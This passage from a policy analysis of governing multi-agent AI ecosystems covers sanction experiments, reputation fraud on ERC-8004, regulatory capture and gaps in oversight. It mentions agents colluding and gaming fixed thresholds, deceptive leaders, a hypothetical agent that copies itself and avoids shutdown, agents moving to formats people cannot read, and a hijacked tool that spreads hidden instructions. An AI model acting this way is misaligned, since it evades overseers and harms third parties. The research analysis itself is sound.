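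One weakness of the experiment is that its measure of success, the collusion score, relies on market concentration and specialisation, which are also among the signs that trigger fines. Firms may have learned to keep these numbers low while still charging too much. Profits were 16% lower than with no rules, which suggests a real effect, but fines may explain part of the difference. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms could learn to game fixed thresholds.

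The governance graph works as a central integrator for a market with two known firms. The program monitors all their output, and neither firm can sell anywhere else. In an open agent ecosystem, a suspended firm might trade elsewhere or return under another name. The experiment supports penalties over written promises, but only where an authority can monitor and penalize every participant.

### When agents have to punish one another

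Punishing another agent usually costs the punisher something, so agents, unlike a program that issues fines, have an incentive to leave it to others. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents would accept this cost. Seven copies of a model each received 20 tokens a round for 15 rounds and could contribute to a shared pot, which grew by 60% and was then divided equally. If all seven shared one pot, each token contributed was worth 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.23 to the contributor.

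In every round, agents also chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not. In the group that allowed them, an agent could spend one token to take three tokens from another member or to give another member one token.

Llama-3.3-70B chose the group with sanctions almost every time and contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than the 18.3 that people contributed in the original experiment. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, chose sanctions 28% of the time and contributed 5.4. Choosing sanctions did not always lead to high contributions, as one version of o3-mini always chose them but contributed only 11.1.

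The most cooperative models rarely punished anyone. Llama used 0.06 punishments for every reward, whereas people had used 1.66. Its agents probably cooperated because they were inclined to, rather than to avoid punishment. Newer models may lack that inclination, which would leave an authority that relies on it with few other ways to secure cooperation.

Other experiments also cast doubt on punishment by volunteers. In one, reported in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the option to punish raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens but did not raise agents' contributions at any model size tested. Agents that contributed more also attracted more punishment.

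The size of the penalty also matters. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), when the model decided how severe punishments should be, agents that refused to cooperate took over the population by the second iteration. When the experimenters set higher penalties, agents switched to cooperative strategies. This supports *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, in which Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue that well-behaved agents are not enough to make a society cooperative and that people should help decide what values agents' institutions embody.

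In most of these games, the agents that punish and those they punish all belong to one group. A game in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) is closer to an ecosystem with many owners. Ten agents in two groups draw on one pool, and each group can punish only its own members. Taking one unit gives an agent 1 but reduces its return from the pool by only 0.3. Each agent ends with 10 if everyone takes the maximum of ten units, but with 30 if nobody takes any. One group can therefore stop its own members from overusing the pool while the other group still drains it, much as West Basin lost water to Central Basin. The paper uses the game to predict how well models work in teams, but researchers could also use it to compare ways of governing several groups.

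### Reputation, contracts and mediators

Leaving a bad centre might be a better deterrent if newcomers could see the centre's record, but *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution. The study tested six language models in four games where each player gains by acting selfishly but everyone does better if all cooperate. It then added mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish player.

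| Mechanism | How it works | Share of the possible gain from cooperation that agents achieved |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents play once | 7% |
| Reputation, with more history | Agents change partners and see a partner's past, including how that partner's own partners had behaved | 23% |
| Reputation | Agents change partners and see a partner's recent actions | 32% |
| Repetition | Agents keep the same partners for many rounds | 59% |
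| Mediation | Agents can let a third party act for them | 70% |
| Contracts | Agents agree on payments that depend on what each does | 80% |

A simple game shows why the last two help. If two players both cooperate, each gets 2 points. If both refuse, each gets 1. If only one refuses, that player gets 3 and the other gets nothing, so each player scores more by refusing, whatever the other does. The players can agree to a contract under which anyone who refuses must give the other player 2 points. Refusing then earns 1 point and cooperating earns 2, whatever the other player does.

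A mediator can promise to cooperate on behalf of both players if both appoint it and, if only one does, to refuse to cooperate on that player's behalf. A player can then appoint it without risk of being taken advantage of.

Tewolde and colleagues let the agents propose their own contracts and mediators and vote on them. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group. The agents could choose an authority, but the game enforced the contracts and ensured that mediators kept their promises. Owners of real agents would need a court, a platform or some other body to do this.

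Repetition does not require such a body. It did well, and did even better in a further simulation in which models that earned more points gradually replaced the others, reaching 99% of the possible gain. But repetition requires agents to meet the same partners again, and in an open ecosystem they often deal with strangers.

Reputation, the obvious substitute among strangers, was the least effective mechanism, and more information made it even less effective. The agents cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. A public register of centres' conduct might therefore achieve little unless agents, or the people who instruct them, use it sensibly. Later models may not have this weakness, since the theory allows reputation to work.

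Cooperation among agents can harm others, and Tewolde and colleagues warn that their methods could support collusion. For example, an enforceable contract would have helped the two firms in the Cournot market divide it between them.

### Elected and appointed leaders

In 2024 Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language models share a resource such as the fish in a lake. If they take too much, the resource collapses and the game ends. Smaller models usually destroyed it, while the most capable models of the time did better.

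*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added leaders to GovSim. A leader proposes a policy, sees how much each agent has taken and reports this to the group, but cannot force anyone to take less. The experimenters gave leaders personalities that ranged from altruistic to competitive. Some groups had one permanent leader, some elected a leader from four candidates each cycle, and some had none.

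Across 640 simulations, groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more in total than groups without leaders, and their resource lasted 128.6% longer. They also did better than groups with appointed leaders on average. But the averages hide how much depended on the leader. These are the results for groups of eight GPT-4o agents whose instructions encouraged honesty:

| Leadership | Total harvest | Cycles survived, out of 6 |
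|---|---|---|
| Appointed, seeks to benefit the whole group | 221 | 5.8 |
| Elected | 179 | 4.5 |
| None | 118 | 1.9 |
| Appointed, seeks to outdo the others | 101 | 1.1 |

The best appointed leader outperformed the elected ones, but the worst did more damage than having no leader. Elections protected against a bad appointment because voters usually chose candidates who cared about the group. Appointing a central integrator carries a similar risk of choosing badly.

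Elections protected groups less when voters had few good candidates. In one set of runs, three of the four candidates were mainly out for themselves, and the instructions allowed leaders to deceive. These groups survived for 1.8 cycles on average, about as long as groups without leaders. Voters also relied on the leader to report the true harvest, which no one else could see.

Some of the benefit may also have come from the candidates rather than the elections. Four of the eight agents in these groups were candidates, often including an altruist who took little, whereas the groups without leaders had no altruists. A fairer comparison would give both kinds of group the same members and let only one kind vote.

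## Capture and missing coverage compared across the cases

The eight cases divide governance functions very differently. In the table, "one" means a single body performs a function for everyone in the arrangement, "shared" means several bodies do, and "missing" means nobody does it across owners. The registries and the laws each take two rows because their examples differ so much.

| Case | Identity | Admission | Monitoring | Halting | Incident reporting | Redress |
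|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groundwater basins | One: court | Shared: court sets rights, holders sell them | One: watermaster | Shared: pumpers sue, court orders | One: watermaster | One: court |
| US power grid since 2005 | Shared: regulators | Shared: regulators | Shared: coordinators, operators | Shared: operators, relays | Shared: FERC, NERC | Missing: fines only |
| Web certificates | Shared: authorities | Shared: browser makers | Shared: public logs | Shared: browser makers | One: Mozilla's tracker | Missing |
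| Stock exchanges | Shared: brokers | Shared: exchanges, FINRA | One: audit trail | Shared: listing exchanges | Shared: SEC, CFTC | Shared: exchanges cancel trades |
| Apple's App Store | One: Apple | One: Apple | One: Apple | One: Apple | One: Apple | Shared: courts, regulators |
| Open agent registries | Mostly missing | Shared: each registry | Shared: scanners, researchers | Missing | Shared: security companies | Missing |
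| China's planned agent identities | Shared: registration providers | Shared: registration providers | Missing | Shared: providers suspend identities | Missing | Missing |
| EU AI Act | Missing | Missing for most agents | Missing | One: Commission, through the model | One: Commission, for the most powerful models | Missing: fines only |
| OpenAI's two incidents | Missing | Missing | Missing | One: OpenAI | Missing | Missing |
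| Experimental market with a governance graph | One: experimenters | One: experimenters | One: program | One: program | One: program | Missing: fines only |

The United States and California have no row because they have not yet supplied any of the six functions for agents with different owners.

Apple and the experiment are the only cases where one body performs nearly every function, and in both that body also owns the place where participants meet. In the groundwater basins, a single body performs each of several functions, but these are split between a court and a watermaster, and each can do little without the other. Redress is missing from seven of the table's ten rows. The table cannot show who controls an arrangement, because parties that share a function can have very unequal power, as the browser makers do.

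### Industry and its regulator

George Stigler expected industries to gain control of the bodies that regulate them. AI meets three conditions that, according to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), make this more likely: the technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched news articles about large international AI events for signs of corporate capture. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* reports that they found 27 established patterns of it, and that the methods resemble those of tobacco, drug and oil companies. News articles are good evidence that companies try to influence rules but weaker evidence of capture, because a company can lobby and lose, or can win a rule that also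 serves the public.

An industry may not need to control the regulator if the rules are loose enough. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find that the EU's AI Act relies more on industry self-regulation than earlier EU product laws did. Companies help to write the technical standards and the code of practice, and both leave providers a lot of discretion over how to comply. That discretion matters most for agents, because the existing standards do not yet reflect how agents differ from other AI systems. The power industry's voluntary winter guidance also left companies a lot of discretion.

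Approval by an outside body makes capture harder, since companies then have to persuade two bodies instead of one. But the grid case shows that the outside body must also notice when a needed rule has not been drafted. A regulator of agents would therefore need its own engineers and incident data.

### Platforms that compete with their users

A platform's owner already controls the rules, so it does not have to capture anything. The danger is that it will use the rules to protect its other business, as the courts found Apple did with its payment rules.

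Users can limit this if they can leave. Reid and colleagues warn that agent vendors may adopt different standards, or implement the same standard differently, and that no institution has taken on making their identity systems work together. A clinic that moved its purchasing agent to another marketplace might then lose the agent's identity and its record with suppliers. Losing users also has to hurt the platform. In simulations by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, leaders kept exploiting members because replacements arrived, and a popular marketplace would likewise attract new agents every day.

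Splitting the platform's powers does not require anyone to leave it. The EU now lets Apple check apps for malware but not decide which apps other stores may sell. A similar rule for agents could let a marketplace suspend an agent for fraud, with appeals going to an outside body, and could bar the marketplace from ranking its own agents first. Someone would have to enforce the rule, and the Apple case took years.

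### Large members of a standards body

Large companies helped draft China's agent standard, the grid's reliability standards and the specification for finding agents on the web. These companies often know the most about the subject, so it is hard to separate their influence from their usefulness.

Voting rules affect how easily one member can capture a standards body. Suppose ten owners share a body and one of them generates 60% of the traffic. If votes are proportional to traffic, that owner decides everything. If a proposal also needs the support of six of the ten owners, the large owner needs five allies to pass one, although it can still block any proposal it dislikes. But the large owner could gain more votes by setting up twenty subsidiaries and enrolling them all, so the body would have to know who is behind each member.

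Outsiders with their own power can also constrain a standards body. In 2019, certificate authorities outvoted the browser makers on shortening certificate lifetimes, but had to accept shorter lifetimes anyway. This protected web users only because the browser makers' interests were close to users' interests in this case.

### Fake reviewers

A reputation system can fall under the control of people who hold no office in it. The clearest example so far is ERC-8004, a proposed standard for agents on public blockchains, which are shared ledgers that anyone can read and add to. It went live on Ethereum, one such blockchain, in January 2026, and reached two others, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a few days later. It consists of three registries:

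- an identity registry, where an agent's owner registers it and links to a file that describes its services;
- a reputation registry, where an agent's clients leave scores;
- a validation registry, where independent checkers would record whether an agent did its work properly. Nobody had confirmed a live deployment of it by May.

No company runs these registries, and every score is public. An owner may not rate its own agent, but the registries identify people only by their digital wallets, so an owner could evade the rule by opening another wallet.

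Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and score on the three blockchains up to 13 May and looked for reviewers that coordinated.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
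| Rated agents whose displayed reputation the fakes affected | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with no valid reviews once the fakes are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

These shares are estimates, because a company testing its own software could produce a pattern similar to that of coordinated wallets, so the pattern does not prove fraud. Even if the estimates are too high, the design would be easy to manipulate because the scores do not share a common scale and few records include evidence that the reviewer used the agent. *AgentValve* (2026) notes that if buyers required a score of 90, a single top review would lift the median rated agent above that score on all three blockchains.

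Open records did not prevent any of this, but they allowed researchers to discover the manipulation, just as certificate logs allowed outsiders to discover Symantec's failures. Browser makers could then remove Symantec. Nobody can expel a reviewer from ERC-8004, so Xiong and colleagues could only report the problem to the standard's proposers and recommend changes.

### Ratings that follow the money

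Two newer designs are meant to make fake identities useless without checking who anyone is. Both start from a buyer's own relationships instead of a score that is the same for everyone.

*AgentValve* aims to limit how much trust can flow from honest agents to a group of strangers. Suppose honest agents are together willing to risk $50 on dealings with a group, and a fraudster in that group creates a thousand identities that all vouch for one another for a million dollars each. Honest agents can still lose at most $50, because every path from them to the fakes passes through that limit. The fraudster can raise the limit only by persuading honest agents to extend more trust.

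In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply a similar method to payment records. They link buyers to the providers they have paid, and rate a provider by the paths that connect it to providers the buyer already trusts. They tested three versions on 66 million payments by agents over 157 days, using simulated attackers and 813 buyers. Manipulating the ratings cost an attacker 20% of those buyers' total spending, making it about 23 times harder than manipulating an ordinary system that recommends what similar customers buy.

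This improves on ERC-8004, but the attackers were simulated, and a determined fraudster might find a method they did not try. The payments also averaged only about nine cents, for a total of $6.1 million. A fraudster trying to steal a $10,000 order could afford to spend far more on building a false record. A payment also shows only that somebody bought a service, not that the service was any good.

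### Agents that entrench themselves

Successful agents could also come to dominate a reputation system without faking anything. Reid and colleagues call this "substrate capture". The substrate is the shared infrastructure on which agents act, and agents that gain influence over it gain further influence as a result.

If every buyer's agent chooses the supplier with the most good reviews, a supplier with ten will win the next sale over one with nine. If each sale earns another good review, after a thousand sales the first supplier has 1,010 and its rival still has nine, even if the rival is better. Money could accumulate in the same way. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment in which more capable agents negotiated better deals, and a prediction that such agents could spend their profits on computing power and become more capable still. Established agents could also turn habits that favour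 them, such as keeping prices high, into conventions that new agents learn from the market.

Nobody has observed this at scale. Possible remedies include caps on reputation scores, redistribution and occasional resets. All of them require somebody with authority over the scores, and that would create a reason to capture that authority too.

### Do many centres resist capture better?

Harré argues that giving many bodies a veto protects against capture, because it makes the whole system harder to manipulate. This is true of some kinds of manipulation, but having many vetoes makes other kinds easier.

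Suppose five bodies must all approve a rule. Influencing four of them would cost a company $1 million each, and influencing the weakest would cost $100,000. The company would have to spend $4.1 million to push through a rule that harms its competitors, because it needs all five bodies, but only $100,000 to block an expensive safety rule, because one veto is enough. Dispersed vetoes therefore protect against bad new rules but also make it cheaper to block good ones. In both of the grid's most costly gaps, on trees and on winter weather, the industry had not made the rules binding.

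The web's certificate system is a second exception, because an attacker needs to corrupt only one of its many certificate authorities. Having more browser makers does help, since each can reject the corrupt authority for its own users.

The simulations by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues partly support Harré's claim. In all five runs that started without a leader, group members ended up better off overall than if they had stayed alone, while in four of the five that started with one leader, they ended up worse off. But leaders took most of the gains either way. ERC-8004 is evidence against relying on numbers alone, since it had no central operator and fake reviewers still flourished on all three blockchains.

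So resistance to capture depends more on what a captor has to do than on the number of centres. Having many centres helps when the captor must win over all of them and outsiders can see the evidence, but not when winning over one weak body is enough or when all the centres depend on the same company's model or money.

### Five gaps in open environments

Even an honest authority may not reach the agents that cause harm. Reid and colleagues identify several functions that nobody yet performs for agents in open environments. They describe these gaps as collective action problems, in which everybody would benefit from a solution but no single owner can supply it.

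| Gap | Would an integrator close it? | Could owners close it? | Who stays outside either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trusted issuer of agent identities | Mostly, within its borders | Among regular trading partners | Foreign and self-hosted agents that deal only with one another |
| No reputation system that resists fake identities | Partly, by verifying reviewers | Partly, with ratings based on payments | Newcomers, and free services that leave no payment record |
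| No halt across platforms | On platforms it can order to stop | Only where contracts already bind them | Agents that trade directly |
| No monitoring of the whole population | Partly, by demanding records | Partly, by pooling them | Agents whose owners keep no logs |
| Unshared knowledge of incidents | Largely, if reporting is compulsory | Only if companies accept the embarrassment | Owners who never notice an incident |

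Agent identity still has no equivalent of Let's Encrypt, and registration figures are a poor measure of coverage. The three blockchains had about 173,000 registered agents by mid-May, but the shares that Xiong and colleagues report imply that only about 12,000 (7%) had a valid file listing at least one service. On Ethereum, almost half of the registrations came from 446 batch transactions, and 1% of wallets owned 58.5% of the agents. Some of those wallets probably belong to platforms that register agents for their customers.

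An integrator could require companies to identify their agents. Without one, owners can partly achieve the same result by refusing to deal with unidentified agents. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations do this now by limiting their agents to infrastructure they trust. But neither measure prevents two self-hosted agents from dealing with each other anonymously.

Reputation systems for agents are vulnerable to bias as well as fake identities. When language models collect and summarise opinions about other agents, they tend to give praise too much weight and criticism too little. Reid and colleagues conclude that a platform has to reward negative reports and open its own ratings to audit. In August 2026, they knew of no deployed reputation system that met either this requirement or the one on fake identities. Ramji and colleagues address fake identities but not the bias.

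An integrator could require every reviewer to prove its identity, which would stop most fake reviews. But it would then control a score that could ruin a business, which is a good reason to leave ratings to several competing services. Payment records let owners build such services themselves.

**Halting.** The pieces of a halt across platforms already exist. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, software registries can withdraw a faulty release, and security teams at different companies have long coordinated their responses to cyberattacks. The Cooperative AI Foundation wants automated containment that works at the speed of AI systems. Reid and colleagues find that operators still lack a forum for agreeing on joint action and legal protection when they stop other people's business. Without that protection, a platform that halted a thousand contracts because of a false alarm might have to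 pay for all of them.

Only a law can give that protection against strangers, because owners can waive claims against one another by contract but not anyone else's. Owners can still limit the damage on their own side. If the distributor in the glove order had capped unapproved shipments at 300 cartons an hour per customer, it would have sent 200 cartons and held the rest.

**Monitoring.** A platform can map which agents influence which others because their messages pass through it. In an open ecosystem, no single party carries all the messages. Owners could pool their records voluntarily, but the pool would cover a much smaller share of interactions than of agents. Explaining the glove order, for example, took all three companies' logs. If 60% of owners took part at random, the pool would hold both sides of only 36% of exchanges between two owners, and all three sides of only 22% of exchanges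 among three.

An integrator could demand the missing records from owners in its own country, but it might not understand them. Reid and colleagues warn that agents may drift from ordinary language towards compressed formats that are more efficient but that people cannot read. They suggest requiring agents to attach a readable explanation to what they pass on, but concede that the explanation may not match the actual reasoning.

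**Incident knowledge.** Companies tend to keep failures they discover to themselves, because reporting one embarrasses the company and mainly helps others avoid the same failure. A legal duty to report addresses this directly. It requires little power over agents, since the body receiving reports only has to compare them and warn people. An integrator could close this gap most easily, although OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal shows that nobody can report an incident they have not noticed.

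### Agents without a living owner

Every arrangement in the table above assumes that somebody is responsible for each agent. Reid and colleagues point out that an agent may have no responsible owner, either because someone set it up to act for itself or because it has outlived its owner or become detached from them. If a person running a trading agent on a rented server dies, the agent may keep trading for as long as its account can cover the rent. A court can order the estate to stop it, but only if somebody knows it exists.

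A harder case is an agent that copies itself, pays for its own computing power and avoids being shut down. No owner would control it, although its actions might still be traceable to the organisation that first deployed it. Reid and colleagues recommend limiting an agent's spending and the number of copies it can make, and using less capable models where the task allows. These limits help only if the owner sets them in advance.

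Neither a central integrator nor an association of owners can govern an abandoned agent by giving orders to its owner. They would have to act through the companies it depends on, such as banks, cloud providers and model suppliers. Identities that expire unless a living person renews them would also help, because counterparties would stop accepting the agent once its identity expired, but frequent renewal is awkward for agents meant to run for a long time. Foreign agents pose a similar difficulty, since a country can control their dealings with its own banks and companies but not whether they run.

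### Making only some functions compulsory

Some of these gaps need more authority to close than others, which is the main argument for a mixed design. Harré says that successful organisations often combine three layers of rules. Rules set from above define minimum standards, the people affected help shape a second layer, and local practices develop within the limits of both. He expects local practices to take fewer resources to run, but to spread more slowly and be harder to enforce against anyone powerful enough to ignore them.

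Two questions help decide what belongs in the compulsory layer for agents. Can one party defeat the purpose by refusing to take part? Does the burden of taking part fall on one party while others benefit?

| Function | Suggested arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Compulsory | The reporter bears the cost and others benefit |
| Halting | Compulsory to obey; several bodies may trigger it | Trade would move to any platform that stayed open |
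| Identity | Compulsory for uses that can harm third parties, such as opening bank accounts | The two sides of a deal have no reason to protect anyone else |
| Monitoring | Voluntary in normal times; compulsory access to records after a failure | Constant central monitoring would expose private business |
| Admission | Plural | A single gatekeeper could shut out competitors |
| Redress | Courts, helped by compulsory records | Victims need proof more than they need a new body |

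The design would also keep multiple reputation systems. Exchanges and the power grid already combine compulsory rules with many independent operators, but regulators can find the companies involved. The design would cover an open agent ecosystem less completely. It might still cover more than a single directory would, because it applies to banks, cloud providers and marketplaces as well as agent owners.

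Some writers already propose combining centralised and decentralised elements. In Tech Policy Press, Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz suggest unique identifiers and centralised incident reporting, and ask whether agents need a decentralised, cooperative infrastructure.

Researchers disagree about when to start. Ruan argues that governments and developers should build the missing institutions now, while the agent ecosystem around OpenClaw is still simple. Reid and colleagues agree that shared identity systems, circuit breakers and monitoring will be much cheaper to build now than to add later. The argument against haste is that early mistakes last. Harré, drawing on the economist Daron Acemoglu, notes that technical standards and early regulations create habits and interests that are difficult to reverse. Incident reporting is the safest place to begin, because a badly designed reporting form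 is easier to replace than a badly designed identity system.

### Creeping central power

Supporters of polycentric governance can object that the compulsory part will not stay small. Once a government has a register of agents for tracing harm, the register becomes the easiest place to add other requirements. The government could require a safety certificate, then charge a fee, and then refuse agents that compete with a favoured company. None of these steps needs new technology, and each may look reasonable at the time. China has said it intends to make its voluntary identity codes mandatory. Browser makers began by choosing which certificate authorities to trust, and now they decide how long a website certificate may last.

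Divided powers make such growth harder. The body that issues identities could be required to accept any owner who proves who they are, and only a court could order a removal. Powers could also expire unless a legislature renewed them. These protections are weaker, and the objection is strongest, in a country whose courts and legislature do not act independently. The objection also applies more to identity than to incident reporting, because a body that only receives reports cannot shut anyone out.

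### Too little authority in an emergency

Supporters of an integrator can object that divided powers will fail when there is no time to coordinate. Reid and colleagues give the example of an attacker who takes over a popular tool on a public server. The tool still returns the data agents ask for, but adds hidden instructions. Agents pass these instructions on in their summaries, and within hours the instructions are running at dozens of unconnected organisations. The server's operator could withdraw the tool, marketplaces could suspend infected agents, and cloud providers could disconnect them. But each sees only part of the problem and may wait for somebody else to take the legal risk. MISO hesitated in a similar way during the 2003 blackout because its authority was unclear.

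Stock exchanges avoid this delay by agreeing on the trigger in advance, but agents have no signal as clear as a falling price. Without one, false alarms could make halts more harmful than the failures they prevent. Suppose a real emergency happens once a year and does 100 units of harm if nobody stops it, while each unnecessary halt does 1 unit. One false alarm a week would do 52 units of harm a year, so halts would still be worthwhile, but one a day would do 365, more than the emergency itself.

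Under a narrower power, a public body could order every registry and platform to block one named tool or credential for 72 hours, after which a court would have to confirm the order. Most agents could keep working in the meantime, so a false alarm would do much less harm than a general halt. The order would not remove copies of the tool already installed on people's own machines, but a body that commanded the whole system would have no better way to reach them.
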